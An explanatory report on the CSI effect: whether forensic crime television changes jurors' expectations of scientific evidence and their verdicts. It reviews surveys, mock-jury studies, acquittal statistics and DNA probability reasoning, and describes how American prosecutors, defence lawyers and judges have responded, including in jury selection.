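# The CSI Effect and Jurors' Trust in Forensic Evidence, from DNA to Forensic Software

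## What is the CSI effect, and what would count as over-trust?

The CSI effect is the claimed influence of forensic crime television on jurors' expectations of scientific evidence and, through them, on verdicts. The name comes from *CSI: Crime Scene Investigation*, an American drama that CBS began broadcasting in 2000. Its investigators solve murders in the laboratory, usually within one episode, and many of the culprits confess once they see the results. In the usual account, jurors who watch such shows expect similar evidence at trial, find the real evidence disappointing and acquit.

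The opposite worry is that jurors may trust technical evidence, especially DNA, more than it deserves. This worry is probably older than the series. In the early years of DNA testing, a minority of American courts set an extra condition for admitting DNA evidence. Kaye (2025) suggests in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* that they perhaps did so because they thought jurors would treat it as conclusive. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for American judges, describes how software increasingly does part of the comparing, for other traces as well as DNA. The question of over-trust therefore now extends to conclusions produced by software.

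### From a television series to a courtroom complaint

Writers often date the term "CSI effect" to a USA Today article of 5 August 2004. Cole and Dioso-Villa found an earlier use in Time magazine, from October 2002 (*Should Judges Worry About the 'CSI Effect'?*, 2022, which draws on their 2007 and 2009 articles). Time's reporters described a growing belief that police laboratories could do "everything TV labs can", and forensic scientists' fear that this belief would taint juries.

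The USA Today article, by Richard Willing, linked the idea to a Texas jury's acquittal of Robert Durst, who was accused of murdering a neighbour whose body had been dismembered. According to the passage Tyler (2006) quotes in *Viewing CSI and the Threshold of Guilt*, legal analysts saw the case as an example of television raising jurors' demands. Coverage of the effect then grew quickly, reaching 56 newspaper and magazine articles in 2005 and a peak of 78 in 2006, by Cole and Dioso-Villa's count.

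Prosecutors supplied many of the stories about the CSI effect. When a Los Angeles jury acquitted the actor Robert Blake of murdering his wife in 2005, District Attorney Steve Cooley called the jurors "incredibly stupid". His office had shown motive and opportunity, but Blake had tested negative for gunshot residue, and the law professor Laurie Levenson thought there was clearly reasonable doubt. In Phoenix, the chief prosecutor, Andrew Thomas, published a study of the CSI effect and asked CBS to add a notice that the programme was fiction.

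Commentators had raised a similar alarm in the 1990s, when they announced after the O.J. Simpson verdict and the Menendez brothers' mistrial that juries had become prone to acquit. Tyler recalls that social scientists then checked acquittal rates in the federal courts and five states and found no statistical support for this claim.

### Several claims under one name

Cole and Dioso-Villa found six different claims in the press coverage. They named each one after the people who tend to make it, which can be confusing at first. For example, the "defendant's effect" is a complaint by defence lawyers about something that hurts their clients.

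| Name | Who changes | The claimed change |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prosecutor's effect | Jurors | They acquit, for want of forensic evidence, where they would have convicted had CSI never existed |
| Defendant's effect | Jurors | They find forensic experts more credible, which helps the prosecution |
| Weak prosecutor's effect | Prosecutors | They make up for absent or weak forensic evidence, for instance by explaining why there is none |
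| Producer's effect | Jurors | They learn some science |
| Educator's effect | Students | They choose careers in forensic science |
| Police chief's effect | Criminals | They learn to wear gloves and pour bleach |

Only the top two rows concern mistaken verdicts, and they predict opposite mistakes. The strong prosecutor's effect, if real, means that television produces extra acquittals in cases with little or no forensic evidence, while the defendant's effect, if real, means that it produces extra convictions in cases that have some. Both could be true, since they mostly concern different trials. They conflict when the forensic evidence exists but is poor, such as a smudged print or a hair that merely looks similar. A juror with inflated standards would dismiss such evidence, while a juror in awe of laboratories would convict on it.

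Most of the press took for granted the prosecutors' claim that CSI makes jurors more likely to acquit. Tyler thought it equally plausible that the show makes them more likely to convict. He argued that people want to see a crime resolved, which an acquittal doesn't do, so jurors look for grounds on which they can comfortably convict. Scientific evidence can provide those grounds because the public trusts science. In a 1998 national survey, 40 per cent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, compared with 19 per cent for the courts and legal system. A series in which the laboratory is always right could strengthen that trust. Tyler had no direct test of this argument about jurors' motives, but the prosecutors' claim hadn't been directly tested either.

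Media plausibly have some influence on jurors. Tyler describes an experiment by the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, who showed students a news story about rape, edited to favour either the defence or the prosecution, and then asked what evidence they would need to convict. Those who saw the pro-defence version wanted more incriminating evidence. But news about a type of crime differs from a drama about laboratories, and the finding is little evidence of whether CSI would favour the defence or the prosecution.

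The weak prosecutor's effect should be treated separately because people keep using it as proof of the strong one. Cole and Dioso-Villa call this "hypothesis swapping" and use the Phoenix study as their example. Thomas wrote that television was leading jurors to conclusions contrary to the interests of justice, but he conceded that verdicts had not noticeably shifted from guilty to not guilty. He had documented prosecutors taking precautions, which lawyers who believe in the effect will do whether or not it exists.

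A rival explanation for jurors' rising expectations, if they have risen, is the "tech effect" proposed by Donald Shelton, a Michigan trial judge. In his account, jurors expect more science because technology pervades ordinary life, regardless of what they watch. Cole and Dioso-Villa infer that jurors ought to expect more of a laboratory today than a century ago, because laboratories can do more. A harmful CSI effect would have to be a rise in expectations beyond what real advances justify, so finding only that jurors want DNA evidence does not establish one.

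### How researchers test the claims, and what each method misses

The first evidence for the CSI effect was anecdotal, such as the story of a juror who complained that nobody had dusted the lawn for fingerprints. Such stories may well be true, but they don't show how the same juror would have voted without television, and the jury may have had other, better reasons to acquit.

Surveys of lawyers and judges collect many such impressions, so they measure whether legal professionals believe in the effect. Tyler objects that prosecutors cannot know what jurors were thinking, so their opinions remain opinions however many a researcher collects. A prosecutor who has just lost a case also has an obvious reason to blame television rather than weak evidence.

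Asking jurors themselves is better. *A study of juror expectations and demands concerning scientific evidence* (Shelton, Kim and Barak, 2006) surveyed 1,027 people called for jury duty in a Michigan court that summer. The questionnaire covered their viewing habits, the evidence they expected in various kinds of case, and the verdict they would give on certain combinations of evidence. Such data allow a comparison of CSI viewers with non-viewers, but people choose what they watch, so a gap between them could come from differences in age, schooling or attitude to the police rather than from the programme. Jurors who say they expect DNA evidence may also still convict without it.

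In a mock-jury study, people judge an invented or re-enacted case, and the researcher varies one feature of it between groups. Half might read a transcript with a DNA match and half the same transcript without it. Because participants are assigned at random, any difference in verdicts beyond sampling error must come from the DNA evidence. Researchers have usually varied the evidence but not participants' television viewing, so self-selection is still a problem when they study television's effect. Participants also know that nobody will go to prison. Many are students, which can affect the results. Tyler reports that in research on pretrial publicity, the effect on verdicts was stronger among representative samples of potential jurors than among students.

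Court statistics record real verdicts, so if CSI makes juries acquit, they should show more acquittals after 2000. The figures are hard to obtain, however. Cole and Dioso-Villa approached all fifty states, obtained acquittal rates for felony jury trials from eleven, and could compare the years before and after the programme's debut in only eight. The figures are also hard to interpret. An overall acquittal rate combines trials with and without forensic evidence, so extra acquittals in one group and extra convictions in the other could cancel out. Prosecutors might also drop cases they expect jurors influenced by television to reject, or keep such jurors off the panel, and then a real effect would not appear in the statistics. An unchanged acquittal rate is therefore good evidence against a large change in outcomes, but weaker evidence about how jurors think.

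### What the numbers in forensic testimony mean

Judging whether jurors believe forensic evidence too readily requires knowing how much belief it deserves. For DNA, experts usually express this as a number.

The random match probability is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would have the DNA profile found in the evidence. Analysts calculate it from the frequencies of inherited variants at separate sites in the genome. In an example of Kaye's, one variant makes up 10 per cent of the variants at a given site in the population, and another makes up 50 per cent. The pair then occurs in 2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, of people. If the pairs at ten independent sites were each that common, multiplying their frequencies would give a random match probability of one in ten billion.

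A false positive is a reported match to someone who is not the source. It can result from coincidence, a swapped tube or a contaminated sample, but the random match probability accounts only for coincidence.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the findings are if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In the ordinary case:

likelihood ratio = P(findings if the defendant is the source) ÷ P(findings if someone else is)

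With a clean profile from one person, the numerator of the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the denominator is the random match probability if we ignore laboratory mistakes. So a random match probability of one in a million gives a likelihood ratio of about a million.

Neither number is the probability that the defendant left the trace. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, call this confusion the "source probability error". Someone who makes it hears "one in a million" and concludes that there is a one-in-a-million chance that the DNA came from anybody else. In the United States, more than 300 people may share such a profile, and the DNA alone cannot distinguish them. The opposite mistake, the "defense attorney's fallacy", is to treat a match as nearly worthless because others would match too, ignoring how many people it has ruled out.

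To get from the likelihood ratio to the probability that the defendant is the source, one has to bring in everything else known about the case. Bayes' rule says how:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the other evidence leaves 1,001 people who are equally likely to have left the trace, including the defendant. The prior odds that he left it are 1 to 1,000. He matches a partial DNA profile that one person in 100 has. The likelihood ratio is 100, so the posterior odds are 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent. Counting gives the same result, since about ten of the other 1,000 people would also match by chance, making him one of about 11. If only one person in a million has the profile, the posterior odds are 1,000 to 1, and the probability is 99.9 per cent. Even if he left the trace, he may not be guilty, because people leave DNA in places for innocent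 reasons.

### A benchmark for over-trust

A juror who is nearly certain about the source in the second version of that case has made no mistake. Strong evidence should change jurors' minds a lot, so a jump in convictions when a researcher adds DNA to a mock trial is not by itself a sign of anything wrong. Over-trust means giving evidence more weight than its demonstrated reliability warrants, and a study can't detect it without a figure for how strong the evidence is.

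The most direct benchmark for jurors' trust comes from testing how accurate the method is. Tyler gives an example from eyewitness research, in which John Brigham and Robert Bothwell described two staged identifications to potential jurors and asked how often witnesses would pick the right person. The jurors' estimates averaged 63.5 per cent, while the actual rate in the original experiments was 25.4 per cent. The National Academies explain that, under the official note to the 2023 amendment of Federal Rule of Evidence 702, on expert testimony, judges should obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, based where appropriate on studies of how often it gives accurate results. Without such studies, this benchmark is missing, and a confident juror is trusting a method whose reliability no one has demonstrated.

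Another approach is to check whether jurors' estimates of guilt are consistent with their own beliefs about the evidence. *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, 2013) compared the weight that students and members of a county jury pool gave to DNA with the weight Bayes' rule required. Thompson and Newman refined the method with 541 people recruited online. Participants read about a sexual assault in which the forensic test had been inconclusive and estimated the chance that the defendant was guilty. They then estimated it again, supposing that the test had incriminated him. They also estimated how likely it was that coincidence, a laboratory error or planted evidence would incriminate an innocent man. The researchers could use those answers to calculate how far each person's estimate of guilt should have moved, and compare that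 with how far it did.

This test catches people who contradict themselves but misses those who are consistently wrong. In the example of the one-in-a-million match, suppose for illustration that the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every thousand comparisons with someone who is not the source. The likelihood ratio then falls from a million to about a thousand, and the posterior odds fall from 1,000 to 1 to roughly even. A juror who believes that laboratories never err will still arrive at a probability of 99.9 per cent. He will have applied Bayes' rule correctly to his own assumptions, but he will be trusting the evidence far too much.

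How a study measures belief can also affect its result. Older studies mostly found that people changed their beliefs too little in response to evidence. Thompson and colleagues suspected that some of the Bayesian models had left out sources of doubt such as laboratory error, which made the evidence look stronger than it was and jurors seem too cautious. They also suspected that some response scales left no room to express a very large shift. On a scale that stops at 99 per cent, participants cannot distinguish odds of a hundred to one from odds of a million to one. Thompson and Newman therefore gave some participants a 17-step scale from "impossible" to "certain", on which most steps multiplied or divided the odds by about ten.

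A simpler check, which needs no exact figure, is whether people give more weight to a one-in-a-million match than to a one-in-a-hundred match. If they treat the two alike, they are misjudging at least one of them, although the check does not show which.

Verdicts alone are a poor measure of trust in the evidence in any of these designs, because a verdict depends on both how probable guilt seems and how much certainty the juror demands. Tyler cites studies of people willing to impose the death penalty, the only people allowed on American capital juries. They judged the strength of the evidence much as other people did, but needed less of it to convict. A researcher who counted only guilty votes could easily have mistaken their lower threshold for greater trust in the evidence.

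## Does watching crime television change verdicts?

Prosecutors complain that CSI raises jurors' expectations of the evidence, and that jurors then acquit when the evidence disappoints them. The Michigan judge Donald Shelton and the criminologists Young Kim and Gregg Barak asked about expectations and acquittals separately in their 2006 survey of people called for jury duty. Watching crime television had a weak connection with higher expectations and hardly any with acquittals.

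### What jurors expect

People in Washtenaw County, Michigan, took the survey before any of them went to a courtroom. They marked the evidence they expected to see for several kinds of crime. *A study of juror expectations and demands concerning scientific evidence* reports that 46.3 per cent expected some kind of scientific evidence in every criminal case, and 21.9 per cent expected DNA evidence in every case.

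Expecting DNA evidence in literally every criminal case is asking a lot, because many crimes leave none. People gave more sensible answers about particular crimes. For rape, 72.6 per cent expected DNA, but only 12.2 per cent did for theft, so at least four in ten of those who expected it in "every criminal case" were evidently not thinking of theft. Most people expected fingerprints after a break-in (71.1 per cent) and ballistics evidence in a gun crime (77 per cent).

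To see whether television explained these expectations, the researchers compared people who watched CSI or its spin-offs at least occasionally, about 42 per cent of the sample, with everyone else. They scored "yes" as 1, "unsure" as 0 and "no" as −1. For scientific evidence in a murder case, viewers averaged 0.71 and non-viewers 0.61. For DNA in a physical assault, the averages were −0.07 and −0.21. In 21 of 49 such comparisons, the gap was large enough that chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten. Chance would produce about five gaps that large, so viewers probably did expect more evidence.

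But CSI viewers expected more evidence of nearly every kind. Eight of the 21 gaps involved testimony or circumstantial evidence (facts such as a motive, from which a jury has to infer guilt). The widest gap was for circumstantial evidence in every criminal case, at 0.53 against 0.34. It is hard to see why a drama about laboratories would raise expectations of circumstantial evidence. Viewers may have been more inclined to tick "yes", or more interested in crime to begin with. They also had less schooling on average. Among people whose education ended with high school, 49 per cent watched CSI, compared with 34 per cent of those with a postgraduate education, and the comparisons did not adjust for education.

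Viewers had higher expectations of forensic evidence than non-viewers mainly where that evidence would be relevant, such as fingerprints after a theft or ballistics tests after a shooting. Shelton and his co-authors suggest that viewers may know more about police work. If so, some of the difference in expectations is an improvement.

Even a real rise in expectations may change few verdicts. The gap of 0.10 for scientific evidence in murder cases could come from five viewers in every hundred saying "yes" instead of "no". If one in five of them would then acquit for lack of such evidence, viewing would have changed one vote in a hundred.

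### What jurors would do without forensic evidence

The stories behind the CSI effect are about jurors who acquit. In one sexual assault case, a jury supposedly acquitted despite incriminating DNA because nobody had tested a soil sample from the victim's body. To find out how common such demands for scientific evidence were, the Michigan researchers showed people the reasonable doubt instruction that the state's judges give to juries and asked how they would vote in thirteen one-sentence scenarios. Each scenario lacked either all scientific evidence or one kind, such as DNA. In every scenario, roughly half of the respondents said they weren't sure, which is arguably the best answer before a trial.

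The rest mostly trusted witnesses. In a murder case with an eyewitness and other testimony but no scientific evidence, 31.7 per cent would convict and 17 per cent would acquit. If the prosecution had only circumstantial evidence, about 40 per cent would probably acquit in a murder case. In a rape case with the alleged victim's testimony but no scientific evidence, 14.1 per cent would convict and 26 per cent would acquit, even though many rape trials depend on consent, which DNA cannot settle.

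The researchers concluded from these answers that high expectations of scientific evidence mostly did not become demands for it. Their design can't quite establish that, because no scenario included the missing evidence. Perhaps many more people would have convicted in the murder case if there had been DNA evidence. But viewers and non-viewers judged the same scenarios, so a CSI effect on verdicts should still appear as a difference between the two groups.

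Viewers averaged closer to "guilty" than non-viewers in all thirteen scenarios, on a scale from −2 for "not guilty" to 2 for "guilty". If the prosecutors' complaint were right, viewers would have been closer to "not guilty". The gaps were tiny, between 0.03 and 0.09. A gap of 0.09 would arise if nine viewers in every hundred moved up one step, say from "not sure" to "probably guilty". Only the gap in rape cases without DNA, where viewers averaged −0.06 and non-viewers −0.15, was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Shelton's summary for a wider readership, the National Institute of Justice's *The 'CSI Effect'* (2008), wrongly reports that viewers were less likely to convict in these cases.

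The same people answered all thirteen questions, so the consistent direction is weaker evidence than thirteen independent results would be. A general inclination to convict, whatever its cause, would push all their answers the same way. But the survey was large enough to rule out much of an effect towards acquittal. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the published averages are consistent with viewers leaning that way by about 0.1 at most in any scenario, on a scale that spans four points.

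These results are people's predictions of what they would do after reading one sentence. A juror may behave differently after a week of testimony in which a defence lawyer points out every test the police didn't run.

### Television or technology?

If CSI explains so little of these high expectations, they must have another cause, and Shelton proposes the tech effect. Shelton, Kim and Barak tested this idea in *An Indirect-Effects Model of Mediated Adjudication* (2009) by surveying 1,219 people called for jury duty in Wayne County, which includes Detroit. Expectations there were even higher.

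| Evidence expected | Washtenaw County, 2006 | Wayne County, 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence in every criminal case | 46.3% | 58.3% |
| DNA in every criminal case | 21.9% | 42.1% |
| Fingerprints in every criminal case | 36.4% | 56.5% |
| DNA in a murder case | 45.5% | 74.6% |
| DNA in a rape case | 72.6% | 88.9% |
| DNA in a theft case | 12.2% | 24.2% |

The counties differ too much for the table to show a rise over two and a half years. Washtenaw is a wealthy university area where 82 per cent of the respondents were white. In Wayne County, 60 per cent were white, and incomes and levels of schooling were lower.

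Watching CSI made less difference in Detroit, where 13 of the 49 comparisons between viewers and non-viewers passed the one-in-ten threshold. As in the earlier survey, most people would accept witness testimony without scientific evidence but were much more likely to acquit when the evidence was only circumstantial. The researchers had meanwhile reanalysed the Washtenaw answers about circumstantial and eyewitness cases, allowing for differences between individual jurors, and again concluded that watching CSI did not explain the verdicts.

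To measure the tech effect, the researchers asked people whether they had a computer, satellite television, a navigation device and a mobile phone that could send texts or reach the internet. They analyzed the answers using regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. People who used more sophisticated technology expected more scientific evidence in a variety of cases. So did people who watched more crime and courtroom television of all kinds. Interest in crime news made no comparable difference.

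This gives some support to the tech effect, but it also counts against the claim that television has no influence. Shelton and colleagues call the CSI effect a myth, partly because the link was with crime programmes in general. Yet people who watch CSI tend to watch the others too. In the 2006 survey, the correlation between watching CSI and watching *Law & Order* was 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That makes it difficult to separate the influence of one series from that of the genre, and the distinction hardly matters to a prosecutor. After merging the two surveys, Shelton, Barak and Kim (2012) went further in *Juror Expectations for Scientific Evidence in Criminal Cases*, stating that viewing had no significant relationship with either expectations or demands. That is a fair summary for demands, but it is hard to reconcile with the 21 gaps in expectations in Washtenaw.

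The two explanations overlap. Shelton's account of the tech effect includes the use of crime stories to dramatise scientific advances, so television is one way technology is supposed to affect jurors. People who have never seen CSI can also pick up its picture of forensic science from friends, newspapers and other programmes. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would miss that influence because it reaches both groups. The measure of technology is also imprecise, because owning a navigation device in 2009 probably correlated with age, income and a taste for new things, any of which might affect what someone expects from a police laboratory.

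Kiara Okita's survey of more than 1,200 Canadians, which Cole and Dioso-Villa describe, had broadly similar results. Viewers and non-viewers hardly differed in how accurate or how necessary they thought forensic science was, and in some cases the non-viewers had more faith in it. Neither group considered it infallible or always necessary to establish guilt. Okita thought people had learned about forensic science from a range of films and dramas, not only CSI.

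In a 2016 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, Eatley, Hueston and Price concluded more firmly that the CSI effect had appreciably affected the justice system by changing what jurors expect of the evidence. Their conclusion fits the Michigan surveys, which also found slightly higher expectations among viewers, but it does not settle whether jurors vote differently as a result.

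### What happens in mock trials

Mock-jury studies give people a fuller case to judge, though most of those on the CSI effect have used students. Kimberlianne Podlas (2006) gave 306 students a rape case in which only consent was disputed, so forensic evidence was irrelevant. Podlas considered "not guilty" the only legally correct verdict. Among the students who acquitted, frequent viewers were no more likely than others to cite missing DNA or fingerprints as a reason.

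Podlas's analysis tests whether viewers demand irrelevant evidence, a narrower question than whether they acquit more. Shelton and his co-authors also objected that she had left out the guilty verdicts and had not let students say they were unsure. In a later experiment, Podlas had 538 mock jurors deliberate in small groups about two cases in which forensic evidence was again unnecessary. According to Cole and Dioso-Villa, viewers were no more likely than others to acquit when the evidence warranted a conviction.

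N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks (2007) had 48 students read about a trial that centered on forensic evidence. An examiner had compared a hair from the crime scene with the defendant's under a microscope and overstated what the match proved. CSI viewers thought they understood forensic science better than non-viewers did, and they were more critical of the hair evidence. The two groups' verdicts did not differ significantly, but there were too few participants for this to mean much. If half of them had been viewers, the groups' conviction rates would have had to differ by nearly 30 percentage points to be statistically significant.

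Schweitzer and Saks suspected that the hair comparison looked old-fashioned to people used to television's gadgets. They may be right, but the viewers also had good reason to doubt the comparison, because the examiner had exaggerated. Gwen Jenkins similarly found, among 140 students, that viewers were more alert to possible flaws in a laboratory test. When prosecutors complain about television's harm, they don't mean acquittals by jurors who noticed a real weakness in the evidence.

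Another experiment came closer to supporting the idea of a CSI effect. A total of 178 college students judged a break-in case in which the DNA evidence incriminated the defendant, cleared him or was absent. When there was no DNA evidence, heavy viewers of crime drama rated his guilt lower than other students did. They also did so when the DNA cleared him, which is a reasonable response to such evidence. When the DNA incriminated him, viewing made no difference to judgments of guilt. The differences in ratings did not carry over to verdicts, and the students said little in deliberation to suggest a CSI effect.

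Hawkins and Scherr (2017) point to a simpler influence, the amount of evidence. It affected how sceptical the jurors they studied were of a case, regardless of the type of evidence or what the jurors watched on television. Someone who says after an acquittal that there was no DNA may just mean that there was too little evidence overall.

In all these experiments, people had chosen what to watch. An experiment could in principle assign some people a season of CSI and others a season of something else, then have everyone judge the same case a few weeks later. Without such assignment, even finding no difference between viewers and non-viewers isn't conclusive, because watching might have offset an opposite leaning that viewers already had.

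### Do viewers convict more?

Tyler argued that crime television could as easily make jurors convict as acquit. Some later results fit this argument better than the prosecutors' account, though none of them is strong.

Crime television viewers in Washtenaw County leaned slightly towards guilty verdicts. In *CSI Effects on Jury Reasoning and Verdicts*, Goodman-Delahunty and Tait describe two Australian studies based on an invented terrorism case, in which a young man is accused of placing a bomb on a train. In one, the jurors most conditioned by CSI convicted more often than the rest. In the other, regular viewers attached more importance to interactive visual evidence. According to Cole and Dioso-Villa, the psychologist Steven Smith's studies also found hints that television helps the prosecution, and little sign that it produces acquittals.

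Verdicts may depend more on how realistic people think television is than on how much of it they watch. In a 2017 online experiment, 282 Americans eligible for jury duty read about the trial of a man accused of stabbing a jogger to death. The main evidence against him was DNA, a fingerprint or an eyewitness, depending on the group. After giving a verdict, participants rated how closely television reflects real life. Those who rated it more realistic had convicted more often, with the odds of conviction about 4 per cent higher for each extra point on the scale. The researchers had predicted that people who believed what they saw on television would acquit more when the prosecution had no DNA, but they found no such pattern.

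It's doubtful that crime drama was responsible for this, because the questions were about television in general, including its portrayal of romance. People who found television realistic also thought better of eyewitnesses, fingerprints and DNA, so they may simply be more trusting, and readier to believe both a television programme and a prosecution witness. In an earlier mock trial where the prosecution relied on DNA, how realistic people found crime television was not directly connected to their verdicts, although those who believed in it did think more highly of the evidence.

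Tyler's prediction would be best tested in cases with forensic evidence, where extra trust in that evidence could affect the verdict. All thirteen Michigan scenarios lacked at least some forensic evidence, and most had no laboratory result, so the viewers' lean towards conviction can hardly have come from awe of one. A pre-existing difference between viewers and non-viewers is a more likely explanation than anything viewers learned from the programme.

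### Acquittals before and after CSI

Cole and Dioso-Villa looked for a rise in acquittals after 2000 in felony jury verdicts from the federal courts and eight states: California, Florida, Hawaii, Illinois, New York, North Carolina, Texas and Vermont.

Acquittals were slightly more common in 2001 and 2002, then fell back to the level of 1998–2000. But the rise had begun before CSI did, and the rate had been just as high in 1996. In the federal courts, the acquittal rate fell to 11 per cent in 2005 and stayed there for three years. The location of a trial mattered far more than its date. Defendants were more likely to be acquitted in Florida than in California both before and after CSI began.

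They analysed the figures in two ways. First, they treated each jurisdiction's rate in each year as one observation, which gave them 132 observations between 1986 and 2008. They found no significant difference between the earlier and later periods, whether they placed the break at 2000, 2001, 2002 or 2003 to allow time for the programme to have an effect. But this method gives Vermont as much weight as California, which holds far more trials.

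Cole and Dioso-Villa also counted every trial separately. By this count, acquittals were significantly more common after 2001 and after 2002 than before the programme, though not after 2003. But the same method showed a significant increase between 1997–99 and 2000, which they treat as the last year before the series could have had an influence. When they compared later years with 2000 alone, the increase disappeared, and in one comparison acquittals were less common. With so many trials, even a slight drift will be statistically significant, whatever its cause.

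Charles Loeffler also found no increase in acquittals in New York, Texas, Illinois and California. In Canada, acquittals did rise after 2000, but Benoît Dupont noted that they had already been rising for a long time.

The overall acquittal rate could stay the same even if television changed verdicts, because opposite effects could cancel out. Suppose that 40 of every 100 trials have no forensic evidence and 60 have some, and that juries acquit in 20 per cent of both. Television then raises acquittals to 26 per cent in the trials without forensic evidence and lowers them to 16 per cent in the others. The first group would have 2.4 more acquittals and the second 2.4 fewer, leaving the total unchanged. The change would matter to defendants in both groups, but it would not show up in the court statistics. Researchers would need records of the evidence in each trial to detect it.

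Such exact cancellation would be quite a coincidence, particularly in nine jurisdictions with different mixes of cases. It is easier to believe that prosecutors' precautions offset some of any effect on jurors.

These acquittal rates leave out hung juries, because they cover only trials that ended in a verdict. If 42 per cent of potential jurors watch CSI, as in Washtenaw County, a jury of twelve picked at random will include at least one viewer more than 99 per cent of the time. Where verdicts have to be unanimous, a single viewer who refuses to convict without DNA will deadlock the jury unless the others agree to acquit. Some early press reports blamed CSI for hung juries as well as acquittals. If stubborn viewers were the main problem, the rate of mistrials would be a better measure of the effect.

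Even so, the audience was so large that a strong effect should have been easy to detect. About 30 million people watched CSI on a single night in 2006, according to ratings quoted by the National Institute of Justice. If the programme had made a substantial share of them unwilling to convict on ordinary evidence, it would have changed the work of every criminal court in the country. The figures don't rule out a much smaller effect, perhaps confined to trials that rest on circumstantial evidence, where people in the Michigan surveys were most inclined to acquit.

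### Newer audiences

Most of this evidence comes from when CSI was most popular and people watched it on a broadcast schedule. Zloteanu and Lodge, in *Jurors' expectations and decision-making*, argue that both the CSI effect and the tech effect should fade from jurors' decisions over time. That is plausible if the effects depended on novelty, but it would become harder to test as more people grow up with forensic drama, because fewer would be left to compare them with.

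True crime may need to be considered separately from drama. The 2006 survey covered both dramas and forensic documentaries such as *Cold Case Files* and *Forensic Files*. People who watched more of either type tended to think it more accurate, and the correlation was stronger for documentaries (0.52) than for dramas (0.33). This is understandable because the documentaries cover real cases, but editing still shapes what viewers learn. Shelton describes how the makers of *48 Hours Mystery* filmed a cold case for months, including the two-week trial, and cut the footage to an hour. The programme presented the crime as still a mystery, although the jury had found the defendant guilty.

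Regular viewers of programmes like that might learn to doubt convictions, or to suspect the police of overlooking another suspect, without coming to expect more DNA evidence. Those doubts could also affect a verdict. Researchers surveying today's jurors would have to ask separately about trust in the police and in earlier verdicts, because questions about CSI and laboratory evidence would not reveal such doubts.

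## How have lawyers and judges acted on the claimed effect?

Many lawyers and judges believed in the CSI effect before anyone had tested it, and they changed how they ran trials. In an article described in LLRX's *Forensic Evidence and the CSI Effect* (2010), the legal scholar Tamara Lawson used the term "CSI Infection" for the legal consequences of fearing that jurors are influenced by television. Those consequences can affect a defendant even if the jurors have never watched the programme.

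### What lawyers and judges believe

In 2005, Andrew Thomas's office in Phoenix surveyed 102 Arizona prosecutors with jury trial experience. Thirty-eight per cent believed that a jury had acquitted or deadlocked because there was no forensic evidence to support other, sufficient evidence, according to Judge Harrell's concurring opinion in *Amardo Annier Atkins v. State of Maryland* (2011). A similar share of Florida prosecutors believed this in another survey. Almost eight in ten of the Arizona prosecutors believed that the forensic evidence disappointed jurors, according to an article by Thomas that Battaglia quotes in *Jamal Charles and Dwayne Drake v. State of Maryland* (2010).

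Even among prosecutors, most who had noticed disappointment did not blame it for a lost verdict. The 38 per cent is also a share of prosecutors, not of trials, so someone who had tried fifty cases could have answered yes because of a single case.

The Phoenix prosecutors regularly talked to jurors after verdicts, so they were not just guessing. In one of their cases, police had caught a man with drugs in a cigarette pack. He admitted that the pack was his but denied knowing about the drugs. The jury foreman said afterwards that he watched CSI and that investigators should have done extensive fingerprinting and DNA testing, and he persuaded the other jurors that the police had done a poor job. This is about as direct as anecdotal evidence gets, but the man's fingerprints on a drug wrapper would have helped to settle the dispute over whether he knew what was in the pack.

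Surveys that included defence lawyers and judges had similar results. Cole and Dioso-Villa report that respondents generally considered the effect real and important. They also report that most judges in one survey thought CSI had raised jurors' expectations, and many thought it had made convictions harder to obtain. In Robbers's *Blinded by Science* (2008), some trial lawyers and judges pointed to specific cases whose outcomes they thought the effect had influenced.

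Other judges called the effect a myth, and some took a position in between. One Delaware judge, writing in 2007, had seen defendants ask witnesses about tests the defendants knew nobody had done, and considered this a proper tactic. The judge did not find that a CSI effect existed, but thought there was "enough of a possibility of it that it cannot be ignored".

Lawyers may also have a tactical reason to talk about the CSI effect. Cole and Dioso-Villa suggest that each side benefits from press stories about television unfairly helping the other side, because future jurors read them. If so, prosecutors have used this tactic much more successfully than defense lawyers.

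### Questioning prospective jurors

Before an American trial, the judge or the lawyers question prospective jurors. The judge removes anyone who cannot be impartial, and each side may strike a limited number of others, usually without giving a reason. A prosecutor with little forensic evidence might strike devoted CSI viewers, and a defence lawyer might strike them when the prosecution's case depends on laboratory evidence. Neither is likely to gain much, because viewers' verdicts differ little from other people's.

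These strikes can still do harm. When accused of striking a juror for discriminatory reasons, lawyers have said the real reason was that the juror watched CSI, and courts have accepted this. So many people watch the programme that lawyers could give this explanation for a large share of any jury pool.

Steven Saad, an assistant district attorney quoted in Campbell Law Observer's *The Thirteenth Juror*, says that prosecutors have to ask about CSI and make sure viewers understand "that is not how the real world works". Correcting viewers this way goes beyond looking for bias. Cole and Dioso-Villa advise judges to stop lawyers from making statements about what forensic science can really do, because judges can't easily check such statements and they may create bias themselves.

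Courts have mostly allowed lawyers to ask prospective jurors about CSI. In a Mississippi murder case, the prosecutor told prospective jurors that CSI was as make-believe as Scotty beaming people up, then asked whether they could all listen to the evidence without speculating about missing DNA or fingerprints. The state's supreme court found this acceptable in 2009 because he had asked for a verdict based on the evidence, not a promise to convict.

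At the Baltimore trial of Jamal Charles and Dwayne Drake, who were accused of shooting a man dead at his daughter's sixteenth birthday party, the judge told prospective jurors that he assumed many of them watched "way too much TV", and that crime shows were fantasy. He then asked them to stand if they believed they could not "convict a defendant without 'scientific evidence'", regardless of the other evidence and his instructions on the law. Six people stood. The jury convicted both men of second-degree murder.

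Maryland's highest court, then called the Court of Appeals, ordered a new trial in 2010 because of a question the trial judge had put to prospective jurors. Judge Battaglia, who wrote the opinion, objected that the question used the word "convict" without mentioning acquittal, which suggested that conviction was the only option. The state replied that the trial judge was only trying to find people who would disregard everything except laboratory evidence, which is a legitimate aim. But all six people who stood in response were removed for other reasons, so the question did nothing to improve the jury, and all the remaining jurors had heard it.

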